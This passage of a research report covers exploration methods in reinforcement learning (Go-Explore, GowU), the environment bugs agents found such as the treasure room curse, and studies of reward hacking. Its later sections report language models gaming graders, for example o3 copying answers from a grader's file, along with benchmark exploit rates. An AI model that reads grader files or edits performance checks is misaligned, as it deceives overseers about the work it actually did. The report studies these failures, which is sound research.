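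|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 197,376 | 61,508 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 260 | 251 | 160 |
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 412,848 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 19,214 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 9,352 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 18,756 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 79,717 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −4,203 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 44,200 | 12,326 |
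| Venture | 2,281 | 2,628 | 1,187 |

Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 on seven of the eleven games, though only slightly higher on Freeway and Bowling. Its test conditions were harder because they included sticky actions, which Agent57's did not. It used 30 billion frames per game (40 billion for Solaris), compared with 100 billion for Agent57.

During training, however, Go-Explore had the advantage of exploring a deterministic game and restoring saved states, which Agent57 could not do. The frame count leaves out every frame that Go-Explore skipped by restoring a state. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is fair because almost anyone using Go-Explore would have a simulator that can save its state. The count is a reasonable measure of computation, but it doesn't show which method would learn faster if neither could restore states.

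The two methods also have different strengths. Agent57 scored more than twice as high as Go-Explore on Pitfall, Gravitar and Solaris. On Pitfall, Go-Explore beat the average human by 491 points, less than a quarter of what the game's least valuable treasure is worth.

The exploration phase alone found trajectories with above-human scores in all 55 Atari games tested. In 83.6% of the games, the trajectories also beat the best published algorithms. But these scores came from games run without randomness, and the researchers trained policies for only 11 of the games because of the cost.

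### The robot arm

The strongest result outside Atari comes from the simulated robot arm task with four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The program controlled all nine of the arm's joints over their full range, whereas robotics researchers often restrict an arm's movements to make grasping easier.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran Go-Explore 50 times for each shelf. Exploration found a successful trajectory in all 200 runs, using 20 million frames per run. The researchers then trained a policy from each run and counted it as a success if it kept placing the object correctly more than 98.5% of the time for about 20 million frames. By this measure, 198 of the 200 succeeded, each in fewer than two billion frames. The researchers stopped the other two after more than three billion.

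Plain PPO found no reward in 20 runs of one billion frames each. PPO with an exploration bonus also failed, even though it used Go-Explore's cells, so knowledge of the task can't explain Go-Explore's whole advantage. But neither version could restore saved states, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Go-Explore's success depended on that ability.

### The dispute over determinism

The dispute began in November 2018, when Ecoffet and colleagues announced Go-Explore in a blog post. They reported more than 35,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, over three times the previous best. They had tested it with random no-ops but not sticky actions.

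Critics objected mainly to Go-Explore's training, which they said exploited the determinism that sticky actions were meant to remove. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) explains that the Atari 2600 and its emulator are deterministic by design, and that researchers added random no-ops to keep agents from overfitting. Most of the algorithms on the comparison charts had faced randomness throughout training, so in the critics' view they had solved a harder problem.

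Some critics also argued that a program that can rewind the game is planning rather than learning, and that Go-Explore's scores should be compared with those of other planning methods. Go-Explore's developers replied that planners had done badly on this game even with full use of the emulator. UCT scored 0, and a planner called Iterated Width had reached 540 in 2015. Restoring states is therefore not enough by itself, but Go-Explore may not be the best way to use that ability, since most researchers had avoided restoring states as a form of cheating and had never looked for a better method.

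When the team added sticky actions to the test without retraining the policy, its average score without domain knowledge fell from 35,410 to 19,540, which was still above the previous best. Retraining with sticky actions raised the average to 33,836. In the 2019 paper, it was 43,763.

In that paper, Ecoffet and colleagues answered the objection about training by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, the policy has to cope with randomness only once it is deployed. For example, a robot that searches for survivors would normally learn in a simulator first, and it doesn't matter whether that simulator is deterministic. In the second, no good simulator exists, so the agent must face randomness while it learns. The researchers proposed separate benchmarks for the two kinds and said that all their claims concerned the first.

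This is a good defence of the method, since most robot learning does start in simulation, but a weaker defence of the original comparison, which set Go-Explore against algorithms that lacked its advantages. Much of the disagreement was about the purpose of Atari games as a benchmark. Using every feature of the simulator is sensible if the games stand in for engineering problems that have a simulator, but restoring states removes much of the difficulty if the games are meant to test how an agent can learn from ordinary experience.

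### What the policy-based results settle

Policy-based Go-Explore addressed the main objection because it never restored a saved state and trained with sticky actions throughout. It averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. The best earlier scores that Ecoffet and colleagues found for tests with sticky actions were 11,618 and 0, respectively. An archive can therefore help a great deal even when the game is not deterministic and its states cannot be restored.

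These scores don't show how well the method works without domain knowledge, because the researchers never tested it with shrunken images in place of that knowledge. Most of the algorithms it beat used no domain knowledge, so its lead over them could come from the method itself, the domain knowledge, or both.

When both versions used domain knowledge, the one that restores states scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based one on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. Some of that gap may come from other differences, such as the separate robustification phase, and the policy-based scores were still rising when training ended. Even so, the results give no reason to think that restoring states helped only a little.

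Sticky actions also add mild randomness, since they don't change the map, hazards or rewards. Success with them is therefore weak evidence that a method would work in games where chance determines where the agent can go.

### Other reasons why scores differ

In 2021, domain knowledge raised Go-Explore's score 40-fold on Montezuma's Revenge and 15-fold on Pitfall. The Pitfall figure probably better reflects the value of domain knowledge, because a policy can earn so many points on Montezuma's Revenge by repeating the later levels. In both games, only the exploration phase used this knowledge directly, and the final policy played from the screen images.

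**Time limits.** OpenAI Gym, the software through which the agents played, ends a game after 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. This limit often stopped the best agents on Montezuma's Revenge before they had lost all their lives. Without it, one agent from 2019 scored 18,003,200 points and completed 1,441 levels in about 29 hours of game time, and an agent from 2021 frequently passed 40 million points in about 58 hours. The average score of 1,731,645 therefore depends on both how fast the agent plays and how long it survives. Pitfall has a maximum score of 112,000 and its own 20-minute timer, which ends the game before the Gym limit does.

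On Montezuma's Revenge, the average human score is 4,753, the average expert score is 34,900, and the world record at the time was 1,219,200. Go-Explore without domain knowledge scored nine times the human average but less than 4% of the world record, which only the version with domain knowledge beat.

Some researchers count every frame and others count only the agent's decisions. An agent usually makes one decision every four frames, so the same experiment can appear four times as long when frames are counted. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that its bonus made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. If each step covers four frames, these figures correspond to 80 million and 200 million frames.

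Robustification sometimes produces a good policy and then loses it as training continues. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues saved the network about every 14 million frames, tested some of the most promising versions over 100 games each and chose the one with the highest average. That average tends to overstate the chosen network's performance, because a network is more likely to be chosen if it was lucky in testing. If 50 networks were equally good and each average had a random error of about 1,000 points, the highest average would typically be about 2,250 points too high.

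The researchers corrected for this by testing the chosen network on 1,000 new games and reporting only the average from those games. That score is a fair estimate of how well the chosen network plays, but the network was picked as the best from its training run, and the last network from a run of the same length might do much worse. The average also covers only five runs per game without domain knowledge and ten with it.

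The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge returns to zero when it passes one million. The Atari software recorded this as a loss of a million points, so an agent would have learned to avoid reaching a million. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the error in 2021, which let agents learn to beat the human record. The correction made the reward match the real score, but a very good agent trained on the uncorrected software would score lower for reasons unrelated to skill.

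Another software bug prevents players on their last life from moving to the next level. The policy-based agent often encountered this bug because it had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. The researchers avoided the problem by ending each game at the first death. In 2019, they had also removed trajectories that exploited the treasure-room bug before training the policies that used no domain knowledge.

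### Where the Atari games stand in 2026

Go-Explore no longer holds the record for methods without domain knowledge. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduced GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), which also restores saved states but does not use cells. It keeps 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy plays a short stretch of mostly repeated random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with the highest-scoring surviving copy in its group. If scores tie, it chooses the copy whose screen has the highest RND error and is therefore the least familiar.

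Occasionally, the program moves the whole group to the winner's position. If every copy in a group dies, they all go back a few saved positions and try again. The backward algorithm then trains a policy on trajectories from ten exploration runs, much as in Go-Explore.

The table compares GowU's final scores with those of Go-Explore and three bonus methods. MEME is the successor to Agent57, and BYOL-Hindsight is a 2023 method designed to ignore unpredictable noise. The BYOL-Hindsight scores are approximate because Mhammedi and Cohan read them from a chart.

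| Method | Restores states | Sticky actions while exploring | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | No | Yes | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME (2022) | No | Yes | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | No | Yes | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU (2026) | Yes | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

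GowU explored with sticky actions on, which separates the advantage of restoring states from the advantage of a deterministic game. The 2018 dispute had treated the two together. Restoring states remained very useful even when the game was random, so the high scores did not require determinism. The result also supports the critics who suspected that other methods would do well if they could restore states too.

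However, the program can still find a route by luck, because it saves its position after each stretch and can combine several lucky steps.

GowU needed its measure of novelty to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. It didn't finish the level when Mhammedi and Cohan chose the winner at random among the survivors. The RND error was far more useful for deciding which saved state to continue from than as a bonus. This fits the idea that bonus methods fail partly because the policy can't return to promising states, although GowU also differs from RND in other ways.

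GowU also explored faster than Go-Explore. After 400 million frames, its trajectories on Montezuma's Revenge averaged 98,249 points, while Go-Explore's averaged 24,758 after two billion. Training the policy took another 15 to 20 billion frames. Once a program can restore states and choose well among them, finding the rewards takes far fewer frames than learning to collect them reliably.

Mhammedi and Cohan describe these results as free of domain knowledge. The method does work without room numbers or positions, but they adjusted it for particular games. In Pitfall, the program treated any loss of points during exploration as a death, and it kept resetting the game's timer so that exploration could continue past 20 minutes. The timer ran normally in the final tests. In Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote filters for two scoring bugs and included the screen from the moment of the last reward in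 the policy's input. These adjustments provide much less information than a map does, but a method designed without knowledge of the games would not include them.

Methods that do not restore saved states have progressed more slowly. Such methods once scored nothing on Pitfall, but MEME and BYOL-Hindsight both beat the average human on it. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, GowU scored more than 13 times as much as the best of the three bonus methods. In 2025, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still measured how quickly a bonus method starts to make progress in that game.

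Unequal comparisons have continued. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes an archive method that uses homology, a mathematical way of detecting holes in shapes, to guide exploration. On Atari, the method plays a deterministic game and uses Go-Explore's domain-knowledge cells, while the bonus methods it is compared with were tested with sticky actions. The comparison with Go-Explore is fairer because both methods use the same settings.

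### Robot hands, mazes and games that change

Mhammedi and Cohan also tested GowU on four simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to drive in a nail, open a door or carry a ball to a target. In the fourth, a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. The final policies worked from camera images and succeeded in 100% of attempts at the nail task, 98.1% at the door, 95.2% at the ball and 96.1% at the maze. According to Mhammedi and Cohan, no earlier method had solved the three hand tasks from images with sparse rewards and without expert demonstrations or previously collected data.

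In the hand tasks, the exploration program received one extra point when the hand first touched the handle, hammer or ball, and it discarded any copy that later lost contact. It detected contact using data from the simulator rather than the camera. The extra point made rewards slightly less sparse during exploration than in the task itself, but policy training used only the original reward.

Training again took far more frames than exploration. Exploration typically found a way to move the ball within about 70,000 frames, while a reliable policy took about 220 million to train. One reason is that the ball and the target change position in every attempt, so the policy had to learn more than a fixed route. Each policy started from ten demonstrations with different positions and then practised on new ones.

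This matters for games such as NetHack, which creates a new dungeon for each game. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall have the same map in every game, so a policy can score highly by learning one route well. In NetHack, a stored route is of little use in the next dungeon, even if the program can save and restore the game. High scores for archive methods on fixed maps are therefore weak evidence of how well they would do in NetHack. The ball task is closer to this problem, but its variations are much smaller than the differences between dungeons.

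## Unintended shortcuts found by archive and return-to-state methods

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player collects gems worth 1,000 points each. After some time, the game moves the player on to the next level. But if the player performs a particular sequence of actions, the game never moves them on, and new gems keep appearing for as long as they stay. Go-Explore found this bug, which Atari enthusiasts call the treasure room curse, without any hint that it existed.

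An agent under the curse never reaches the next level, but its score can grow without limit. Collecting about 1,200 gems would beat the human world record.

### How often exploration used the bug

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase 100 times on this game without domain knowledge. In 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring trajectory used the bug. More runs may have found it, because this count misses any run in which a trajectory without the bug scored higher.

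The bug probably raised the scores a great deal. The runs averaged 57,439 points, even though 43 of them never finished level 1 and only one finished level 2. The demonstrations from the runs with domain knowledge completed three levels but scored at most 51,900.

Exploration used the bug so often because the agent had to find the right sequence by chance only once. The algorithm can start any number of rounds from a saved state in the treasure room. When one round triggers the curse, its trajectory soon outscores the others that reach the same cells and replaces them. The curse is already active in the new saved state, so later rounds only have to collect gems.

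The fault is in the environment, because the score is a reasonable reward as long as the game advances the player. Dharna and colleagues write that the usual remedy in such cases is to change the environment, for example by fixing the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues left the game unchanged and removed the affected trajectories afterwards.

Researchers use this game to measure how well an agent explores, so the bug defeats the purpose of the experiment: an agent under the curse stays in one room. The same result would be useful to a company testing its own game. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using such searches to find bugs before a game or simulator goes on sale.

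Nobody has tested whether a policy could exploit the curse reliably in a stochastic game. The trigger may need exact timing, which sticky actions can disrupt. But the trigger has to work only once, and the agent loses little by failing, since the game then moves it on to a level with another treasure room. If the trigger worked on one visit in four, an agent that reached five treasure rooms would have a 76% chance of setting off the curse at least once.

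### The filter and the knowledge behind it

Before training a policy, Ecoffet and colleagues took each run's trajectories at the highest level in the archive and selected the one with the highest score.

If an archive holds one trajectory that collected 90,000 points in the first treasure room and another that reached level 2 with 30,000, the filter drops the first trajectory and keeps the second. This works because the curse makes it impossible to leave the treasure room. A trajectory that reached level 2 must have left the first treasure room, so it can't have triggered the curse there.

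The filter is a single comparison, but to write it the researchers had to notice the bug and understand that it blocks the way to the next level. They also needed the level of each trajectory, which the screen images alone don't provide. Their program calculated it using knowledge of the map, adding one to the level whenever the character left the treasure room.

The experiment counts as free of domain knowledge because the exploration phase never used the level number. But the demonstrations were chosen using the level number, so the final policies' average of 43,763 points depended partly on people having recognised the bug.

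The filter can't detect the curse in the highest level that a run has reached. If a trajectory triggered the curse in the second treasure room and no other trajectory reached level 3, the filter would keep that trajectory, which would probably have the highest score.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their results don't rule it out. Only one of the five final policies finished level 2, yet the five scored about as much on average as the trajectories that completed three levels. The policies may have collected many gems before leaving the first treasure room in the normal way, or some may have used the bug in the second treasure room. A breakdown of each policy's points by level would show which happened.

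The filter depended on the archive having kept other solutions. All 57 runs that finished level 1 still contained a trajectory that passed the filter, because trajectories that used the curse could replace others in the treasure room's cells but not in cells they never reached. In 51 of those runs, a method that kept only its best solution would have had none that passed.

### Why favouring the highest level helped

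Ecoffet and colleagues also ran the exploration phase 50 times with domain knowledge. None of the highest-scoring trajectories in these runs used the bug, so they needed no filter.

They attribute this to the rule for selecting cells, which divided a cell's weight by ten for each level it was below the highest level reached. Once a run had reached level 4, the rule cut the weight of a cell in the first treasure room to a thousandth. A trajectory under the curse gained more gems only when the algorithm selected one of its cells and explored for another 100 actions, so its score grew slowly while other trajectories moved on through the game.

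Without this rule, the agent could easily have ended up exploiting the bug. These runs averaged 148,220 points and 9.1 levels, or about 16,000 points per level, so sixteen extra gems would have added about as many points as a new level. The agent avoided the bug because the designers had built in a preference for progress, using a measure that the curse couldn't increase.

The rule takes effect only after some trajectory has reached the next level. Until then, the treasure room of the highest level reached keeps its full weight, and the algorithm can return to it as often as to any other part of that level. Ecoffet and colleagues say these runs spent less time on the bug, which suggests that some of them still found it.

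### What changed in 2021

The preprint of the 2021 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues doesn't mention the curse or describe a filter for it. But the researchers had changed how they chose demonstrations, which may have reduced the bug's influence. They considered only trajectories that reached the end of a game, and chose the shortest of those with the highest score.

This rule is meant to prevent a different shortcut. In a game such as Skiing, where the agent only loses points, the starting position has a score of zero, which is higher than the score of any completed run. If the program chose the highest-scoring trajectory in the archive, it would choose one with no actions. The fault would lie in comparing finished games with games that had barely begun. Randomness wouldn't remove this shortcut, because doing nothing is easy to repeat.

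The same rule affects the treasure room. A trajectory under the curse can serve as a demonstration only if the agent loses all its lives or reaches the time limit of 400,000 frames. Without domain knowledge, exploration in 2021 averaged 24,758 points on Montezuma's Revenge, less than half the 2019 figure, although each run lasted 2 billion frames instead of 1.2 billion. The lower score is consistent with fewer points coming from the bug, but the researchers had also changed the cells and the selection rule.

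The scores for other games suggest another flaw, a ceiling set by six-digit score counters. In seven of the 55 games, the exploration phase averaged between 998,800 and 999,999 points, and no game's average was above a million, the point at which a six-digit counter runs out. On Frostbite, it averaged 999,990, while the average human scores 4,335.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the software treated the score counter running out as a loss of a million points. If the same happens in these seven games, the best possible trajectory ends the game just before the counter runs out, and the search would have adapted to a flaw in the environment.

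This would be hard to repeat in a random game, because a policy that went slightly too far would lose almost everything. The researchers trained no policies for these seven games, so this is untested. Such an adaptation would be consistent with the aim of scoring highly, but it would make the scores a poor measure of how much better one method is than another.

### Sacrificed lives in Montezuma's Revenge

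Policy-based Go-Explore must return to a stored cell by playing the game, and in Montezuma's Revenge it learned to lose lives on purpose. When the character dies, the game puts it back where it entered the room, so the agent used deaths to return quickly to the entrance and to get past hazards. Neither the game's score nor the rewards for reaching subgoals penalized losing a life.

In this game, an agent that has to walk back to the entrance can save time by dying. The policy-based version used a discount factor of 0.99, so a 50-step walk makes every later reward worth about 40% less. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues described death as purely a waste of time because it only returns the character to a place it has already seen. This was true for the version that loads saved states, which can return to the entrance without playing a step.

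The subgoal rules also let the agent return to the entrance by dying, if its route leads back there within the next ten cells.

The agent behaves this way because no constraint discouraged it from losing lives. The behaviour clearly survives randomness, since the agent learned it with sticky actions throughout. It is surprising but doesn't by itself defeat the aim, because the agent still has to explore the rooms and collect their treasures.

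A software bug that is absent from the original Montezuma's Revenge stops a player on the last life from moving on to the next level. This bug is separate from the treasure room curse. It didn't affect the 2019 experiments because exploration always stopped at the first death, so the agent never played on its last life.

The agent could have avoided the problem by keeping one life in reserve, but it didn't learn to, probably because the benefit came too late. It may have used up its lives so long before reaching the treasure room that discounting made the next level's rewards almost worthless at that point.

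Ecoffet and colleagues point out that their fix, ending each game at the first death, doesn't make the game any easier. But it also stops the agent from sacrificing lives as a strategy, even in ways unrelated to the bug.

The 2019 version had also ended the game at the first death, but for an unrelated reason. The program that tracked the character's room looked for sudden jumps across the screen, and a death could cause a jump that looked like a change of room. The rule prevented this shortcut before anyone had seen an agent use it.

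### Death as teleportation in Pitfall

Death is more useful in Pitfall, where the game always returns a dead character to a fixed place on the left of the screen. A character that enters a room from the right and soon dies therefore skips to the other side, past any hazards in the middle. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues noticed this shortcut and deliberately left it available by letting each game continue until the character had lost all its lives.

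The game is working as its designers intended, and the researchers knew about the trick and allowed it, so it is neither a bug nor an oversight on their part. The trick should also work in a game with randomness, because the place where the character reappears doesn't depend on timing. Ecoffet and colleagues don't report how often the agent used it, during exploration or afterwards.

The trick probably made little difference to the score. It helps only when the character is moving left, and the character loses a life with each use, so it can help in only a few of the game's 255 rooms. The agent still has to reach the treasures, so the aim of the task is unchanged.

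Losing lives would be more serious in some of the tasks that these games are meant to represent. In a game, a player can use up spare lives. A simulated robot searching a disaster area might also save time by letting itself be destroyed if the simulator then restarted it closer to a survivor. This would earn a higher reward unless the designers included the cost of the robot in the reward function.

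### The key that reappeared

The agent that Salimans and Chen trained from a recorded human game also found something its designers didn't expect. Nearly nine minutes into a game of about twelve minutes, a key it had already taken reappeared, and the agent used it to continue along a different route from the one in the recording.

Two descriptions of this event give different causes. In their paper, Salimans and Chen call it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, and explain that enough time had passed for the key to return. In the notes accompanying the code, OpenAI says the agent exploited a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the original console.

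If the key is a feature of the game, a human player could use it the same way on the original console, and neither the reward nor the environment is faulty. If it comes from the emulator, the environment is faulty, and the agent's route wouldn't work on the console. The paper's explanation is more specific, but only a test on the original console would settle the question.

The backward algorithm may have helped the agent discover the key, because an agent that starts several minutes into the game may find that the key has already returned. An agent that always starts at the beginning has to survive until the key returns.

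If the key returns after a fixed time, random delays to the agent's actions won't prevent it from appearing, but the agent might not survive long enough to use it. The agent's score fell sharply with sticky actions, and it averaged only 8,400 points when it took a random action 1% of the time. Since the key returned late in the game, most of these attempts probably ended too early for the key to matter.

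In both cases the agent still had to move through the rooms and collect treasure, so the trick doesn't defeat the aim. Salimans and Chen attribute the agent's lead over the human recording to extra diamonds, so the trick doesn't seem to account for that either.

### Throwing the object onto the shelf

Some shortcuts don't depend on a bug or an unusual game rule. In the robot-arm experiments by Ecoffet and colleagues, the arm sometimes threw the object onto the shelf. The reward did not discourage throwing, and neither did the penalty for taking the object off the shelf again.

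Throwing the object is reasonable if it is a ball but not if it is a cup, the example Ecoffet and colleagues use to introduce this kind of task. The reward does not include the requirement to handle the object gently, so whether throwing defeats the aim depends on information the agent never received.

Training may encourage throwing, because both the choice of the first demonstration and the learning algorithm favour quick solutions. The researchers didn't report how many of the successful policies threw the object. A policy that threw accurately could still reach the high success rate they required.

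## Does wider exploration find more shortcuts?

An agent can only exploit a bug it has come across, so a search that covers more of an environment should find more bugs. But better exploration lets designers reward the real goal directly, which removes a common source of loopholes. It can also lead an agent to abandon a shortcut for a better strategy.

### The odds of meeting a rare exploit

Suppose that one trajectory in 10,000 triggers a bug that pays more than honest play. If the trajectories are independent, the chance that at least one of n triggers it is

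1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

Suppose also that one trajectory in 1,000 completes the task as intended and the program keeps only the highest-scoring trajectory. The result then depends on how long the search runs.

| Trajectories | Best one uses the bug | Best one does the task | Neither found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

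With the same reward and environment, a short search is more likely to return the intended solution, while a long one almost always returns the bug. Rare bugs also add up, since a hundred different bugs that each appear once in a million trajectories are together as likely as the single bug in this example.

Large training runs make far more attempts than this. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language-model run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks. If one attempt in ten million triggered an exploit, a run of that size would trigger about ten. A bug that exists in only one of many training tasks would have far fewer chances to appear.

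An archive makes exploits deep in an environment easier to reach. Suppose two 30-step corridors share an entrance, and one leads to the goal while the other leads to a bug that gives more reward. An agent acting at random needs about a billion tries to reach the end of either corridor, so in practice it reaches neither, and the bug does no harm. If Go-Explore stores every step as a cell, it reaches both ends in under 4,000 tries on average, and its highest-scoring trajectory is then the one that uses the bug.

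The same process also produces legitimate discoveries. Dharna and colleagues describe Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move broke so many conventions that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A search that ranks trajectories by score doesn't distinguish a brilliant move from one that exploits a bug, since both are unusual and both score highly.

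### Sparse rewards as a safety measure

With good enough exploration, designers could drop the intermediate rewards and reward only the real goal. The household robot from the start of this report would then get no reward for moving closer to the coffee machine, so it would have no reason to stay in a dead end. Designers would also have fewer chances to make a mistake in a reward with fewer parts.

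A sparse reward still needs a test of success, and that test can be wrong. In *Motif*, the NetHack agent's reward for finding the Oracle was very sparse, yet the agent earned it by hallucinating in the game. Dropping intermediate rewards therefore makes training depend more on a single check.

Learned rewards have a similar problem to hand-made ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a language model learned to exploit a reward model, a second network that graded how helpful its answers were. The grades went up while performance on complex reasoning got worse. This is a good reason to prefer checking answers directly where possible, but the experiment compared sources of reward and didn't vary how often reward arrived.

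### Camping in NetHack

In the 2021 NetHack competition, a common example of how a dense reward goes wrong, many agents scored highly by staying near the surface.

The NetHack score doesn't always match progress towards winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low, so it also reports a separate measure of progress towards winning. However, the score doesn't simply reward staying put. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), early scores come mainly from killing monsters and descending to new levels. An agent that stays on the first level is safer but gives up the points for descending.

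The competition is weaker evidence about learning than it first appears, because the best agents were all symbolic, meaning that people had written their rules by hand (*Playing NetHack with LLMs*, 2024). The winner, AutoAscend, stays on the first level until its character reaches experience level 8 and then descends quickly. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) found that in some games AutoAscend spent a very large number of turns on the first level and went little further, while in others it descended as far as dungeon level 11. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) also describes entries that intentionally kept the agent on the top levels.

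Skilled programmers chose camping because they thought it was a good way to get a high score, which is evidence of a flaw in the reward. The competition doesn't show that a learning algorithm discovered the behaviour, though. Some of the camping is also sensible play, because a stronger character survives longer further down.

A sparse reward for winning the game wouldn't have fixed the competition, because no agent would have received it. Winning requires completing a quest, getting through around 50 levels and collecting several special items, and the top entry's median score was only just above what the game's community considers a beginner's score. The argument for sparse rewards applies only where exploration can reach the goal.

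### Exploring out of a shortcut

Exploration can also help an agent that has settled on a poor strategy. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite search queries so that a search system would find better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system ranks its top ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods, the model tended to copy the user's query unchanged.

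Copying the original query was initially safer than rewriting it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663, while the untrained model's rewrites scored 0.637. The reward was therefore deceptive, since the model's first attempts at the intended task received less reward than copying. One of the earlier methods had also instructed the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one.

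Wang and colleagues replaced that instruction with one that encouraged the model to try different rewrites. They also tested a small penalty for copying the query exactly.

| Training condition | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the query if no rewrite is better | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Instruction to explore | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Instruction to explore, plus a penalty for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

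The new instruction accounts for all the improvement. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copying but slightly lowered the score, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be. Wang and colleagues call these changes to the instruction and the reward forced exploration, but they didn't test a wider search with both left alone.

Copying the query is also an unusual kind of reward hacking, because the reward measured what the designers wanted and was higher for good rewriting than for copying. Exploration can lead an agent out of such a shortcut. But if a shortcut earns more reward than the intended behaviour, as it can with the treasure room curse, the reward gives an agent that finds both no incentive to abandon the shortcut.

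Encouraging a model to explore may not be enough to make it look for alternatives. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in small grid worlds built to test AI safety. It used GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The models settled on exploitative strategies, even when they were prompted to explore or given a longer history of their moves.

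An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's choice of words, didn't help either. A small bonus made no visible difference, and a large one made the model's output nonsense. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* explains that the model needed to follow a different course of action for a whole attempt, but the bonus only varied individual words. This resembles the trade-off behind derailment.

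### Early work on capability and reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition of hackability in 2022. They showed that if an agent can choose any policy, including any stochastic one, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If two reward functions use genuinely different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. A finite set of policies may not include such a change, and Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable pairs can then exist.

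The theorem supports the view that a wider choice of behaviour brings more ways to hack the reward. But it is about which policies exist, while exploration determines which of them an agent finds. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be negligible.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards in four environments, including traffic control and an Atari game. They compared the reward each agent received with a separate measure of what the designers wanted, while varying network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward but scored lower on the separate measure.

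In some cases the change was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This kept the motorway traffic fast but left the car stranded and raised the average journey time. The designers would have seen no sign of this in the small networks' behaviour.

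None of the four variables affects exploration alone. Longer training gives an agent more chances to find an exploit, but it also reinforces whatever behavior earns reward. A larger network may exploit a loophole because it can carry out a strategy that a smaller one can't, even if both have seen the same part of the environment.

### Hacking rates after reinforcement learning

Several recent studies count how often language models exploit their tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on computer tasks such as processing data and analysing logs, in an isolated system where they could read files and run programs. Thaman then used fixed rules to search the logs of each run for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files, editing the code that measures performance or inventing intermediate results.

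In one task, a model had to filter a 50-megabyte log and extract certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps if done properly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file the grader used and copied the answers from it in two steps. Listing a folder is a normal way to start work, and a model that hadn't done so would have had to process the log.

Thaman mainly compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but kept the same opportunities to cheat.

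| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Capability, at least as measured by task success, doesn't explain these differences. R1-Zero succeeded only slightly more often than V3 but used exploits about 23 times as often. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about as often as o3 and used no exploits on the standard tasks. Claude's training also included reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high exploit rate.

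R1-Zero also counts against the idea that rewarding only the real goal prevents a model from exploiting shortcuts. DeepSeek trained it with rules that checked the final answer and its format, without a learned reward model. However, the benchmark's tasks differ from the ones R1-Zero trained on, so the model's exploits there don't show that the original reward was flawed.

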